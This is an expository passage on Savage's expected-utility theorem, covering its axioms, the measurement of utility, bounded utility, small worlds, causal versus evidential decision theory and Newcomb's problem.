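Von Neumann and Morgenstern's argument needs three conditions, and Savage could now derive all of them for gambles.

1. Ordering: the person's ranking of gambles is complete and transitive.
2. Independence: for any gambles *f*, *g* and *h* and any probability *p* above 0, the person prefers *g* to *f* if and only if they prefer "*g* with probability *p*, otherwise *h*" to "*f* with probability *p*, otherwise *h*".
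3. Continuity: if *g* is better than *f* but worse than *h*, there is exactly one probability *p* at which the person is indifferent between *g* and "*h* with probability *p*, otherwise *f*".

Ordering comes directly from P1. Independence comes mainly from P2 and the reduction principle. Suppose *p* is 0.3, and divide the states into ten equally probable events, in each of which *f* and *g* yield their consequences in the usual proportions. The person chooses whether to get *f* or *g* in three of these events, and gets *h* in the other seven. By P2, the seven events don't matter, so the choice depends on the preference between *f* and *g* given the other three. Since only probabilities matter, this preference is the same given any one of the ten events. By the businessman's reasoning, it is then the same given three of them as given all ten. Savage uses P6 to cover values of *p* that are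 not fractions.

P6 also leads to continuity. As *p* rises, the mixture of *h* and *f* gets better, so at some point the person switches from preferring *g* to preferring the mixture. They must be indifferent at that point, because P6 would preserve a strict preference under a small enough change in *p*, and the switch would then have to come somewhere else.

### Measuring a utility

We can now measure the utilities that we invented for the omelet example. We assign utility 0 to the worst consequence, no omelet and five ruined eggs, and utility 1 to the best, a six-egg omelet. To find the utility of a five-egg omelet, we offer you a choice between having it for certain and a gamble that yields the best consequence if some event occurs and the worst otherwise. You might prefer the five-egg omelet if the event has probability 0.5, and the gamble if it has probability 0.95. If you are indifferent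 when the probability is 0.8, a five-egg omelet has utility 0.8 for you, or 80 on the earlier scale.

Since each utility is the probability of winning an equally good bet, we can see why people who satisfy the axioms maximise expected utility. Suppose the sixth egg is good with probability 0.9. Using the saucer gives you a 0.9 chance of a six-egg omelet with a saucer to wash, which has utility 0.95, and a 0.1 chance of a five-egg omelet with a saucer to wash, which has utility 0.75. By independence, we can replace each of these consequences with the gamble that you consider equally good. Your overall chance of the best consequence is then

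0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.75 = 0.93,

and otherwise you get the worst. Using the bowl gives you the best consequence with probability 0.9 and otherwise the worst. You prefer the saucer because 0.93 is more than 0.9. The expected utility of any act between the best and worst consequences is the chance of winning a two-consequence bet that is exactly as good as the act.

In *Savage for dummies and experts*, Abdellaoui and Wakker (2020) apply this replacement argument directly to acts. They show that Savage did not need to translate acts into lotteries, a step they think made his proof harder to follow and less general.

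We don't need to know the best and worst consequences in advance. Suppose you remember a restaurant breakfast that you like even more than a six-egg omelet. If you are indifferent between the omelet and a 0.5 chance of this breakfast, with the worst consequence otherwise, the breakfast has utility 1/0.5 = 2.

The choice of 0 and 1 is as arbitrary as the choice of 0 and 100 for the freezing and boiling points of water. If *u* is a utility function for a person, so is *v* = *au* + *b* for any positive number *a* and any number *b*, and the person has no other utility functions. Ratios of differences are the same on every scale, so going from no omelet to a five-egg omelet is worth four times as much to you as going from five eggs to six. But it makes no sense to call a six-egg omelet 1.25 times as good as a five-egg one, because adding 1 to every utility would change that ratio to about 1.11.

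The method measures utility only for someone who satisfies the axioms. In Buchak's theory with *r*(*p*) = *p*², a person who is indifferent at 0.8 gives a five-egg omelet a utility of 0.8², or 0.64. On this account, the rest of what looks like fondness for small omelets is caution. We can't tell from this one comparison which account is correct, though further choices of the kind Allais described could help.

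The method also assumes that a prize is worth the same however likely the person was to win it. Pawitan and Lee call this chance neutrality. A million dollars should feel the same whether the chance of winning it was one in a million or one in a billion. Someone who enjoys beating long odds would have to count that enjoyment as part of the consequence.

### Acts with infinitely many consequences

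So far, the acts have had only finitely many consequences. Savage argued for allowing infinitely many because infinite sets often make mathematics much simpler. Geometry would be very difficult if we assumed that only finitely many points in space could be told apart. Similarly, it is easier to treat a firm's income as continuous than to count cents. Infinite sets are useful in this way even though finite ones may seem to cover every practical case. For example, the length of a human life has finitely many possible values if we round it to the nearest microsecond and ignore the chance of living for more than a thousand years.

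The first six axioms do not settle how to rank acts with infinitely many consequences. Savage's example uses the whole-number lottery, in which every number has probability 0 and the even numbers together have probability 1/2. Suppose the consequences are scores from 0 up to, but not including, 1. A person values each act by its expected score plus a bonus, which is the probability that the score falls within a given distance of 1, in the limit as that distance shrinks to 0. An act with finitely many possible scores gets no bonus, because its highest score is some definite distance below 1. The person therefore ranks such acts by expected score alone. Savage reports that this person's preferences satisfy P1 to P6, even though the bonus can change how they rank acts with infinitely many possible scores.

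| Act | Score if the number *n* is odd | Score if *n* is even | Expected score | Bonus | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *f* | 0 | 1 − 1/*n* | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| *g* | 0.5 | 1 − 1/*n* | 0.75 | 0.5 | 1.25 |

Getting a score for certain is worth only that score, which is less than 1. So the person prefers *f* to every score that *g* could yield, but prefers *g* to *f*.

Savage's last axiom, P7, rules this out. Write *g*(*s*) for getting the consequence of *g* in state *s* for certain. For any acts *f* and *g* and any event B,

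- if *f* ≼ *g*(*s*) given B for every state *s* in B, then *f* ≼ *g* given B, and
- if *g*(*s*) ≼ *f* given B for every state *s* in B, then *g* ≼ *f* given B.

Under P7, if you would be willing to exchange *f* for any consequence that *g* might yield, you should be willing to exchange *f* for *g*. Savage thought this was in the spirit of the sure-thing principle. Baccelli and Hartmann point out that P7 adds something specific only when acts have infinitely many consequences. Savage suspected that he would have needed little or nothing like P7 if he had assumed countable additivity from the start.

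### Why utility must have limits

In 1954 Savage thought people might reasonably assume that utility has an upper and a lower limit, but he chose not to because the assumption would be awkward in practice. Fishburn and Savage later discovered that the axioms already imply these limits. Wakker (1993), in *Unbounded Utility for Savage's "Foundations of Statistics," and Other Models*, notes that Savage had not foreseen this.

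A version of the St Petersburg game, which Bernoulli's paper made famous, shows why. Suppose there are consequences with utilities 2, 4, 8 and so on without end. You toss a fair coin until it lands tails, and you get the consequence with utility 2 if this happens on the first toss, the one with utility 4 if it happens on the second, and so on. Each possible length of the game adds 1 to the expected utility, because the utility doubles whenever the probability halves. The axioms then lead to a contradiction.

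1. You prefer the game to every consequence. Take one with utility 1,000. Change the game so that it pays only the lowest prize if it lasts more than 1,000 tosses. The changed game has an expected utility slightly above 1,000, so you prefer it to that consequence. By P7, the full game is at least as good as the changed one.
2. Now improve the full game by raising its first prize from utility 2 to utility 4. You must prefer the improved game, because it is better with probability 1/2 and otherwise the same.
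3. But you prefer the original game to every prize in the improved one, so by P7 the original game is at least as good as the improved one.

P6 had already ruled out single consequences that are infinitely good or bad. Savage mentions Pascal, who held that salvation was infinitely good, and remarks that a doctor who really treated a patient's death as infinitely bad would soon have no patients. With P7, the axioms also rule out a series of better and better consequences whose utilities grow without limit. If there is no limit to how much money a person could have, they cannot value every extra dollar equally. Their utility also cannot grow with the logarithm of wealth, as Bernoulli proposed, because logarithms have no upper limit. Similarly, if there is no limit to the number of lives that could be saved, a person cannot value each further life saved as much as the first.

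The result also affects statistics. Statisticians often assume that the penalty for a wrong estimate is proportional to the square of the error, so the penalty is unbounded if the error is. Savage wanted to keep using such penalties, with caution, because he thought very large errors are usually so improbable that misjudging their penalty hardly matters.

Wakker thinks the main fault lies in requiring a complete ranking of all acts, including those with infinite or undefined expected utility. His own theorem drops this requirement, keeps suitable versions of Savage's other axioms, and adds truncation-continuity. If an act is better than some act with finitely many consequences, it must still be better after we put a high enough cap on its consequences. A matching condition applies to very bad consequences. The ranking then excludes the St Petersburg game, and utility can be unbounded.

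*Unbounded Expected Utility* (Fishburn 1975) gives axioms for ranking probability distributions. These axioms also allow unlimited utility, provided every distribution ranked has a finite expected utility. The forum essay *Utility need not be bounded* traces the problem to the way Savage's and similar systems treat infinite games. It modifies Savage's axioms so that some people with unlimited utility satisfy them, along with everyone who satisfied the original axioms.

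These changes seem reasonable. Savage wanted axioms for detecting inconsistency, and valuing every life equally does not look inconsistent. The inconsistency appears only when a person also has to rank a game that they would prefer to any of its possible prizes.

### The full theorem

Pawitan and Lee find this part of Savage's book hard to navigate, because no theorem in it states exactly what the first six axioms together imply. All seven axioms together give the following result.

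A person's preferences among acts satisfy P1 to P7 if and only if there are a probability P, defined for every event, and a utility function *u* with upper and lower limits, such that for any acts *f* and *g*,

*f* ≼ *g* if and only if EU(*f*) ≤ EU(*g*).

Here *u* assigns different utilities to at least two consequences. P is finitely additive, and every event has a part with any given fraction of its probability. Only one P fits the person's preferences, and *u* is unique except for the choice of scale and zero point.

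If an act has infinitely many consequences, we find its expected utility by dividing the range of utilities into narrow bands. For utilities between 0 and 1, we could use 100 bands of width 0.01. We multiply the probability of each band by the utility at its lower edge and add the results, then do the same with the upper edges. The two totals differ by 0.01, and the expected utility lies between them. Narrower bands bring the totals as close together as we like. In mathematical notation, the limit is the integral

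EU(*f*) = ∫ *u*(*f*(*s*)) dP(*s*).

P is unique only if the utility of a consequence is the same in every state, as in the example of the two husbands. Baccelli (2021) points out in *Expected Utility in 3D* that if we let utilities vary with the state, we can give everyone who satisfies the axioms the same probabilities and attribute all the differences between their choices to their utilities.

Utilities are less affected, because in the alternatives Baccelli considers, the utility function in each non-null state is a rescaled copy of the original, so the ratios of utility differences do not change. He concludes that choices largely reveal what a person wants but not what they believe.

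Baccelli adds that probabilities and utilities could also vary with the act. A manager's hard work might make high profits more likely but less enjoyable. Suppose an act yields utility 1 with probability 1/2 and 0 otherwise. We could equally suppose that the act raises this probability to 3/4 and lowers the utility of success to 2/3, since the expected utility is still 1/2. If the changes cancel out in this way for every act, the person's choices stay the same.

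### The work each axiom does

| Axiom | What it requires | What it does in the proof |
|---|---|---|
| P1 | The ranking of acts is complete and transitive | Puts all acts in a single order |
| P2 | Consequences that two acts share do not affect the preference between them | Defines preference given an event, and makes probabilities add up |
| P3 | The order of consequences is the same given any event that is not null | Lets one ranking of consequences apply everywhere |
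| P4 | The size of the prize does not affect which event to bet on | Makes "more probable" well defined |
| P5 | Some consequence is better than another | Supplies a prize to bet |
| P6 | Changing an act in a small enough event does not upset a strict preference | Turns the order of events into numbers, and supplies a gamble for every probability |
| P7 | An act is at least as good as another if it is at least as good as each of the other's consequences, and likewise for "no better than" | Extends expected utility to acts with infinitely many consequences |

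The table includes P3 even though it follows from the others, as Hartmann proved.

Some of these axioms are claims about rationality, and others are structural assumptions that make the proof work. Abdellaoui and Wakker separate them by asking whether everyone who maximises expected utility must satisfy each axiom. Such a person must satisfy P1 to P5, provided they are not indifferent among all consequences. They must also satisfy P7, because if every consequence of *g* has a utility at least as high as the expected utility of *f*, the expected utility of *g* must be at least that high too, and the same holds in the other direction. But a person who maximises expected utility in the omelet problem violates P6, because the problem has only two states.

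This test does not settle which axioms are rational requirements. P5 passes it, but someone who doesn't care what happens has not made a mistake in reasoning. Completeness passes too, though the person with the two holidays does not seem irrational. Transitivity, P2 and P7 are the clearest claims about rationality, whether or not we accept them. P3 and P4 are partly rules for describing consequences, as we saw with the bathing suit and the umbrella. P6 combines a claim about values, that nothing is infinitely good or bad, with a structural assumption that events can be divided without limit. Savage makes two more structural assumptions outside the list, that every function from states to consequences is an act and that every set of states is an event.

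Adding an endless series of coin tosses often satisfies the structural part of P6, but the person must then rank many more acts, such as having an omelet if the first 40 tosses follow a certain pattern. The person with the strange ordering of five horses could not do this without violating an axiom, because the larger ranking would yield probabilities that match that ordering, and no such probabilities exist. Savage's theorem therefore shows only that this person's preferences can't be consistently extended to the larger set of acts. This seems to be a defect, since anyone can toss a coin, but it is less obvious than preferring pies in a circle.

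### Other ways to derive expected utility

Later theorists changed mainly the structural assumptions. They kept some form of ordering and something like P2, but found different things to measure with.

Francis Anscombe and Robert Aumann (1963) used lotteries with known probabilities as the consequences of acts. For example, you might get a spin of a roulette wheel for one prize if the sixth egg is good, and a spin for another if it is rotten. The wheel makes your probabilities easy to measure: if you are indifferent between getting a prize when the egg is good and having a 0.9 chance of the same prize on the wheel, your probability for a good egg is 0.9. Their approach works for any number of states, so it does not need P6. But it takes some probabilities as given, while Savage wanted to derive all of them from preferences. This assumption is modest if people agree about the probabilities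 on a roulette wheel. Abdellaoui and Wakker report that economists now use this framework more than Savage's for theories of ambiguity.

Another approach uses the consequences themselves to measure. Gul (1992), in *Savage's theorem with a finite number of states*, derives expected utility for finitely many states from continuity and a condition similar to independence. Hens (1992), in *A Note on Savage's Theorem with a Finite Number of States*, keeps the sure-thing principle and the requirement that preferences between consequences not depend on the state. He replaces P6 with continuity over consequences and also assumes smooth preferences.

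Wakker describes a version in which the main axiom compares exchanges. Suppose you are indifferent between the two acts in each row.

| First act | Second act |
|---|---|
| $0 if it rains, $20 if it is dry | $15 if it rains, $10 if it is dry |
| $15 if it rains, $20 if it is dry | $35 if it rains, $10 if it is dry |

In the first row, going from $0 to $15 in the rain makes up for losing $10 in dry weather. In the second, going from $15 to $35 makes up for the same loss. The two steps must therefore be equal in utility, and more steps of this kind would give us a utility scale for money without using coin tosses. Wakker's axiom, tradeoff consistency, requires that such measurements never contradict one another. The method needs consequences that vary continuously, so it suits amounts of money better than the outcomes in the omelet example.

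Abdellaoui and Wakker stay closest to Savage. They replace P6 with two weaker conditions that follow from his assumptions. The first rules out an infinite sequence of equally probable, mutually exclusive, non-null events. The second, solvability, applies when an act is worse than *g* if it yields one consequence on an event B, and better than *g* if it yields a better consequence there. B can then be divided so that the act is exactly as good as *g* when it yields the better consequence on one part and the worse on the other.

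Their theorem covers some worlds with finitely many states, such as the roll of a fair die when the only consequences are winning and losing. It also allows countable additivity without requiring it. They consider only acts with finitely many consequences, so they do not need P7, and utility can be unbounded. But if some state cannot be divided into less probable parts, solvability rules out three consequences of different value. The omelet problem has six, so even this version would require adding something like a coin.

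## Choosing the description of the decision

Savage's theorem applies to a set of states and a set of consequences that somebody has already chosen. A person can satisfy all seven axioms within such a description and still be misled by it. Something listed as a consequence may itself be uncertain, which can distort the probabilities, or the person's own acts may influence which state is true.

### Consequences that are really acts

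Savage thought it ridiculous to plan a whole life at once, but his theory, taken literally, gives each person only that one decision to make. He discussed this grand decision "tongue in cheek", but he thought his theory could be realistic only if the separate decisions people actually make work like smaller versions of it.

Savage's example is a man, Jones, who can buy a sedan or a convertible for $1,000, or keep his money. In the simplest analysis, Jones chooses among three certain enjoyments. But the convertible is fragile, and he will think it worth having only if he gets a long holiday somewhere warm. He would want neither car if an illness in the family were about to ruin him, and he would be glad of either if prices were about to soar. Owning the convertible therefore doesn't settle what will happen to him. In a fuller model, it is an act whose consequences depend on his holiday, his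 family's health and prices in general. Savage suspected that people can never get close to describing a consequence in the strict sense.

Savage then defined a small world precisely. We begin with the full model, which he calls the grand world, and group its states into events. Each event is one state of the small world. We then pick a finite number of grand-world acts, such as owning the convertible, and call them the consequences of the small world. A small-world act assigns one of these consequences to each small-world state. This determines what happens in every grand-world state, so each small-world act corresponds to a grand-world act. The person's preferences among small-world acts are their preferences among the corresponding grand-world acts.

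### The wrong probabilities from consistent choices

Suppose Jones thinks there is an even chance that his employer will move its office out of town. Any car would be three times as useful to him if the office moved. The utilities are again invented.

| Prize | Office moves (1/2) | Office stays (1/2) | Expected utility in the full model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convertible | 90 | 30 | 60 |
| Sedan | 60 | 20 | 40 |
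| No car | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Someone now offers Jones tickets that award cars according to whether the office moves. A ticket for the convertible if the office moves is worth ½ × 90 = 45 to him, and a ticket for the convertible if the office stays is worth ½ × 30 = 15. In the small world, the convertible is one consequence with utility 60, so the tickets can have these values only if the probability that the office moves is 3/4 and the probability that it stays is 1/4.

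Savage gives the general formula. If *h* is a better prize than *g*, the small-world probability of an event B is

Q(B) = P(B) · E(*h* − *g* given B) / E(*h* − *g*),

where P(B) is its probability in the grand world and E(*h* − *g*) is the expected gap in utility between the prizes. Comparing the convertible with no car gives ½ × 90/60 = 3/4 for the move, and comparing the sedan with no car gives ½ × 60/40 = 3/4. The two prizes agree, so Jones's choices among tickets are perfectly consistent. If we add a series of coin tosses to the small world to satisfy P6, they satisfy all seven axioms.

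Savage calls a small world that satisfies the axioms a pseudo-microcosm. It is a true microcosm only if its probabilities and utilities also agree with those of the grand world. P1, P2 and P7 carry over from the grand world automatically (P7 because the small world has only finitely many consequences), but P3 to P6 have to be checked. Savage was somewhat surprised to find that a pseudo-microcosm's utilities always agree with the grand world's, so only its probabilities can differ. Jones can therefore use the utilities 60 and 40 in the small world even if its probabilities are wrong.

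The mismatch does no harm as long as Jones chooses only among these tickets. A ticket that awards the sedan if the office moves and the convertible if it stays is worth ½ × 60 + ½ × 30 = 45 in the full model, and ¾ × 40 + ¼ × 60 = 45 in the small world. But if he infers a probability of 3/4 from his choices and uses it in other decisions, he can choose wrongly. For example, he would accept a bet that gains him 100 units of utility if the office moves and loses him 200 if it stays, because it is worth 25 at a probability of 3/4, although it is worth −50 at his real probability of 1/2.

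Adding another kind of prize can expose the problem. If money is equally useful to Jones wherever the office is, he will be indifferent between staking cash on the move and against it, but he would much rather stake a car on the move, which violates P4. This test works only if some prize varies in value differently from the others, so it would not have helped with Mr Smith, whose wife's death halved the value of every sum of money. The arithmetic is the same in both cases, although the value of Jones's cars depends on the state only because the small world leaves out what he would use them for. According to *A parsimonious theory of evidence-based choice* (2016), Savage told Aumann that his discussion of small worlds reflected his awareness of such difficulties.

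A pseudo-microcosm is a microcosm only if the expected gap in utility between two prizes is the same given every small-world event. Jones's case fails this condition, because the gap between the cars is 30 if the office moves and 10 if it stays. Savage disliked the condition because nobody can check it without taking the grand world much too seriously. He thought people were unlikely to mistake a false microcosm for a real one, but he called the lack of a practical test "ground for caution".

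He was confident that the condition holds in cases like drawing numbered tickets from a drum. The number drawn normally has no bearing on the rest of a person's life, so a car is worth the same to them whichever ticket wins it. It is much less obvious that the condition holds for elections, illnesses or office moves, which affect people's lives in many ways besides deciding their bets.

### How much detail is enough

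Savage's definition derives small-world preferences from grand-world ones, but real people have only small worlds. As Thoma explains it, Joyce answers that a person may rationally use a small world to the extent that they are justified in believing they would make the same choice using the grand world. Thoma thinks this may be too strict. Someone may be fairly sure that a fuller analysis would favour a different act and still reasonably stop, if the difference is slight and the analysis would take a lot of work.

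Bradley (2014), in *Decision Theory: A Formal Philosophical Introduction*, also weighs the quality of a decision against the effort of reaching it. He adds that a feature is worth including only if the choice is sensitive to it and the person can judge it. Someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella should consider rain and ignore dust storms on Mars. But if they have no idea how likely rain is, there is little point in building the table around the weather. In Bradley's view, Savage never explained, to his own satisfaction or anyone else's, how to turn a grand-world problem into a suitable small-world one.

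A more radical response is to stop treating the grand world as the standard. In Savage's ideal, a person has already taken everything into account implicitly, so spelling out more of it cannot change the choice. *Defeasible Decisions* treats such changes as normal. We saw one in the omelet problem, where the bowl became the better choice once we added to the table the possibility that a rotten egg is harmless. On this approach, a person starts with a small model and enlarges it while deliberating.

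This could expose the person to a sure loss. They might accept one bet, think further, and then want a second bet that guarantees a loss when combined with the first. The paper's reply is that nobody who had committed to the first bet would take the second. That seems right as long as the person remembers the first bet and counts it as part of their situation, which is part of describing the decision correctly.

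### Preferences made during the analysis

All of this assumes that Jones has preferences for an analysis to uncover. Shafer (1986) doubts this in *Savage Revisited*. Defenders of Savage usually say that experiments in which people violate the axioms are irrelevant because the axioms are norms. Shafer answers that the argument for the norms relies on assumptions about people that experiments have refuted. He holds that people construct their probabilities and preferences while they think about a problem, as well as the small world in which they make these judgments.

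Jones's choice of car shows how this could happen. He may have no preference between the cars until he starts thinking about holidays, illness and inflation, and the result may depend on which of these occurs to him. In that case, an expected utility calculation doesn't reveal a preference he already had. Shafer sees it as an argument by analogy between Jones's problem and that of a gambler in a pure game of chance. The analogy is sometimes convincing, but sometimes a different kind of argument gives Jones a better reason to choose. The one small world Savage felt sure about was a lottery, which fits Shafer's view.

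Savage's main use for the axioms was to check his own decisions for consistency. This use can survive the criticism, because people can check preferences they have only just formed. Bradley argues for checking them because someone whose present judgments cannot be extended to a complete and consistent set risks self-contradiction as they form opinions on further questions, and will certainly contradict themselves if they form enough. He admits that this reason is not decisive, because the person could revise the old judgments if a contradiction arose.

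But Shafer's view does change what the numbers mean. If Jones had built a different small world, he might have ended up with a different probability, equally consistent with everything else he thought. In that case it is misleading to say the theorem reveals his degree of belief, since he had no exact one before he began.

### Possibilities nobody thought of

Leaving something out to save time is different from never having thought of it. *Savage's Theorem Under Changing Awareness* (Dietrich, 2016) describes a planner deciding where on an island to build a nuclear power plant. The planner's states are not exhaustive if he has never thought of a tsunami. They are too coarse if he thinks of "a tsunami" without distinguishing the directions it might come from. His list of consequences can also be incomplete or too coarse.

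Savage's theory fixes the states and consequences in advance, so it cannot represent a person discovering a new state. Dietrich replaces Savage's single framework with a family of frameworks, one for each way the person might conceive of the world. His six axioms imply that the person maximises expected utility within each framework and follows three rules when moving between them.

- The utilities of unaffected consequences may change scale and zero point, but the ratios of their differences stay the same.
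- The probabilities of unaffected events all change in the same proportion.
- Events that count as having objective probabilities, in a sense his theory defines, keep them.

Suppose the planner assigns a probability of 0.9 to having no disaster and 0.1 to an earthquake. He then learns about tsunamis and assigns them a probability of 0.1. By the second rule, the other two probabilities fall to 0.81 and 0.09, so having no disaster is still nine times as likely as an earthquake. If he later ruled out a tsunami, ordinary updating would bring him back to 0.9 and 0.1. For this reason, Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø, who reached a similar result in 2013, called this kind of updating reverse Bayesianism.

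Karni and Vierø define each state by what every act would lead to, as Karni did in the omelet problem. Discovering a new act therefore divides the existing states more finely, and discovering a new consequence adds states that were missing. In their theory, only probabilities change as awareness grows, but Dietrich finds that utilities may have to change too.

These rules only constrain what the planner does with his other probabilities once he has decided how probable a tsunami is. They also allow his beliefs to depend on how he describes an event. Dietrich gives the example of a person who thinks war between two countries is likely, until they notice that one country would have to attack the other and that each attack is improbable. The person's probability for war might fall from 0.3 to 0.1, with 0.05 for each attack, without any news. By Savage's standard, at most one of these two small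 worlds can be a microcosm. The more detailed one is probably the better guide here, but the person could only find that out by thinking of the detail.

### Acts that change the state

A table can also mislead when its consequences are complete. In the earlier example of the student deciding whether to study, the states were passing and failing the exam. We can now assign utilities to the consequences.

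| Act | Pass | Fail |
|---|---|---|
| Study | 8 | 0 |
| Don't study | 10 | 2 |

Not studying is better by 2 in each state, so it wins at any single probability of passing. But the student will pass with probability 0.9 after studying and only 0.2 otherwise. With these figures,

studying is worth 0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × 0 = 7.2, and

not studying is worth 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 2 = 3.6.

The student should study, and this holds whenever studying raises the chance of passing by more than 1/4. The axioms don't reveal the mistake of using a single probability for both acts. An act in Savage's scheme is only a row of the table, and a row doesn't show how choosing it affects the chances of the columns. The person drawing up the table has to make sure that the acts don't influence the states.

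Karni addressed this problem by letting each state specify what would happen under each act. The probabilities below are one way to match the student's chances of 0.9 and 0.2.

| Act | Pass either way (0.2) | Pass only with study (0.7) | Pass only without study (0) | Fail either way (0.1) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study | 8 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 7.2 |
| Don't study | 10 | 2 | 10 | 2 | 3.6 |

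Not studying is no longer better in every state, because studying gains 6 in the second. The student also doesn't need to know exactly how the probability is divided among the four states, because the expected utilities depend only on the total chance of passing under each act. For example, probabilities of 0.15, 0.75, 0.05 and 0.05 produce the same expected utilities. This makes it less worrying that nobody ever finds out which of the four states was true.

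The number of states can still become unmanageable. Heckerman and Shachter point out in *Decision-Theoretic Foundations for Causal Reasoning* that with *c* consequences and *a* acts, a person needs to distinguish at most *c*ᵃ states. That limit is four states for two consequences and two acts, and 10³ = 1,000 for ten grades and three revision plans.

David Lewis and Robert Stalnaker proposed similar repairs. Lewis used states he called dependency hypotheses, each a complete account of how the consequences depend causally on the acts. Stalnaker suggested describing a state by a list of statements of the form "if I did this, that would follow". Bradley presents both as ways to handle cases where adding detail to the states cannot make an act's consequence certain. If the world is not deterministic, for example, even a full description of how somebody tosses a coin may not settle how it lands.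 We can instead describe a state as one in which the coin would land heads if somebody tossed it, without listing the conditions that would make it do so.

### Jeffrey's alternative

Jeffrey avoided the repair by changing the theory. In *The Logic of Decision* (1965), acts, states and consequences are all propositions, such as "I study", "I pass" and "I study and pass". Probabilities and utilities both apply to all of them. The value of an act A is

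V(A) = P(S₁ given A) · u(A and S₁) + … + P(Sₙ given A) · u(A and Sₙ),

where P(S given A) = P(A and S)/P(A). The student can use the original table, with 0.9 and 0.2 as the probabilities of passing given each act, and gets 7.2 and 3.6 directly. Jeffrey thought of V(A) as measuring how welcome the news would be that one does A.

In Jeffrey's theory, the four-state table gives the same values, as does any other way of dividing up the possibilities. Under Savage's formula, not studying had the higher value in one table and studying had it in the other. Joyce considers it a major advantage of Jeffrey's theory, for anyone who has to rely on small worlds, that the values don't depend on the table. In Jones's case, "I own the convertible and the office moves" and "I own the convertible and the office stays" are separate propositions, with utilities of 90 and 30, so the convertible doesn't need a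 single value. Jeffrey's theory also needs no constant acts.

Jeffrey's theory allows Jones to use a rough description, but this advantage depends on his giving the coarse propositions the right utilities, which isn't easy. To arrive at 90, he must average correctly over all the holidays, illnesses and prices that the proposition leaves open. Bradley observes that the number a person picks reflects their uncertainty about things they cannot list, and should be open to revision.

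His theory also has problems that Savage's does not. It requires people to assign probabilities to their own acts, which some philosophers reject. If the student is certain they won't study, P(study) is 0, and the formula for the chance of passing given study divides by zero. *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* emphasises that in Savage's scheme people have beliefs only about states outside themselves.

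Another drawback is that preferences no longer determine a single probability, even if we accept Savage's convention about utility. Suppose one person gives an event a probability of 1/2, with utility 1 if it happens and −1 if it does not. Another gives it 3/4, with utilities of 2/3 and −2. Both value the uncertain prospect at 0, because ½ × 1 − ½ × 1 = 0 and ¾ × ⅔ − ¼ × 2 = 0. If we adjust the rest of the second person's numbers in the same way, the two rank every proposition alike. Joyce restores uniqueness by adding axioms about which propositions the person considers more likely, so beliefs no longer have to be inferred from preferences alone. According to the encyclopedia entry *Savage, Leonard James*, Joyce's theorem replaces constant acts with the requirement that preferences can be coherently extended. The theorem also leaves open how to interpret "the probability of a state given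 an act", which philosophers disagree about sharply.

### Newcomb's problem

In 1969 the philosopher Robert Nozick published a puzzle in which different readings of the decision lead to different choices. A clear box contains $1,000, and an opaque box contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. You can take only the opaque box or take both. A very reliable predictor has already filled or emptied the opaque box based on its prediction of your choice. It put the million in if it predicted that you would take only the opaque box, and left the box empty if it predicted that you would take both.

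| Act | Million in the opaque box | Opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Suppose the predictor is right 99 percent of the time whichever choice people make, and treat dollars as utilities. Jeffrey's formula uses the probability of the million given your choice:

- taking one box is worth 0.99 × 1,000,000 = 990,000
- taking both is worth 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 11,000.

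The formula would favour one box even if the predictor were right only 51 percent of the time. This approach is called evidential decision theory because it treats your choice as evidence about the state.

Causal decision theorists object that your choice has no effect on a box that is already filled. They count only what an act brings about. If *p* is your probability that the million is there, taking one box is worth 1,000,000*p* and taking both is worth 1,000,000*p* + 1,000. Taking both is therefore better by $1,000 whatever *p* is.

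The two theories can also disagree in more ordinary cases. Before researchers established that smoking causes lung cancer, interested parties suggested that a common cause might produce both the cancer and the inclination to smoke. If that had been true, smoking would have been evidence of cancer without causing it. An evidential theorist might then seem committed to giving up smoking just to have better evidence about their health, which would be like avoiding the doctor to avoid being diagnosed with an illness.

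Defenders of taking one box reply that people who do so end up much richer. With these figures they average $990,000, against $11,000 for those who take both. But the contents of the boxes were already settled when each person chose, and anyone who took both would have had $1,000 less by leaving the clear box behind. This seems a good reason to take both boxes once they are filled. It doesn't show that a person who learned about the predictor in advance would be wrong to want to be someone who takes one box.

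Jeffrey wanted to recommend taking both boxes, so he added a condition called ratifiability. A choice is ratifiable if it still looks best by the probabilities you will have once you have decided on it. If you decide to take one box, you become nearly sure that the million is there, and then you wish you were taking the $1,000 as well. If you decide to take both, you become nearly sure that the opaque box is empty and are glad to have the $1,000, so only taking both is ratifiable. In some other problems no choice is ratifiable, so the condition cannot settle every case. The philosopher Ellery Eells argued that evidential decision theory already recommends taking both if we represent the problem correctly.

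### Which side Savage's scheme is on

In both the Newcomb table and the student's first table, one act is better in each state, although the other goes with better results. The repair to the student's table added a state in which the student passes only if they study. The corresponding state in Newcomb's problem would be "the million is there only if I take one box", which has probability zero because the predictor has already acted. The repaired table therefore has the original two states, and Savage's formula favours taking both boxes. Lewis showed in 1981 that Savage's theory agrees with a leading version of causal decision theory when the states are divided in the right way, and he counted Savage's theory as a causal decision theory.

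In *Von Neumann-Morgenstern and Savage Theorems for Causal Decision Making* (2019), Gonzalez-Soto, Sucar and Escalante call Savage's theorem "associative", meaning that it relies on correlations, and say that the consequences in it have probabilities conditional on the chosen action. That description fits Jeffrey's formula better than Savage's, which contains no probabilities conditional on acts.

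Their own theorem is nevertheless similar to the repaired table. It covers a person who does not know how their acts produce effects and assigns probabilities to several causal models. Suppose the student assigns probability 0.8 to a model in which studying raises the chance of passing from 0.2 to 0.9, and 0.2 to a model in which the chance is 0.2 whether or not they study. The chance of passing after studying is then 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.76. Studying is worth 0.76 × 8 = 6.08, which is still more than 3.6.

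Savage's formula alone doesn't make his theory causal, however, because we can describe Newcomb's problem with other states.

| Act | Prediction is right (0.99) | Prediction is wrong (0.01) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 | $990,000 |
| Take both | $1,000 | $1,001,000 | $11,000 |

The predictor is equally reliable whichever choice you make, so these states are independent of your act in the sense that learning your choice does not change their probabilities. Taking one box now has the higher expected utility under Savage's formula, and choosing it violates no axiom. A causal theorist will object that these are not proper states, because once the box is filled, your choice determines whether the prediction is right.

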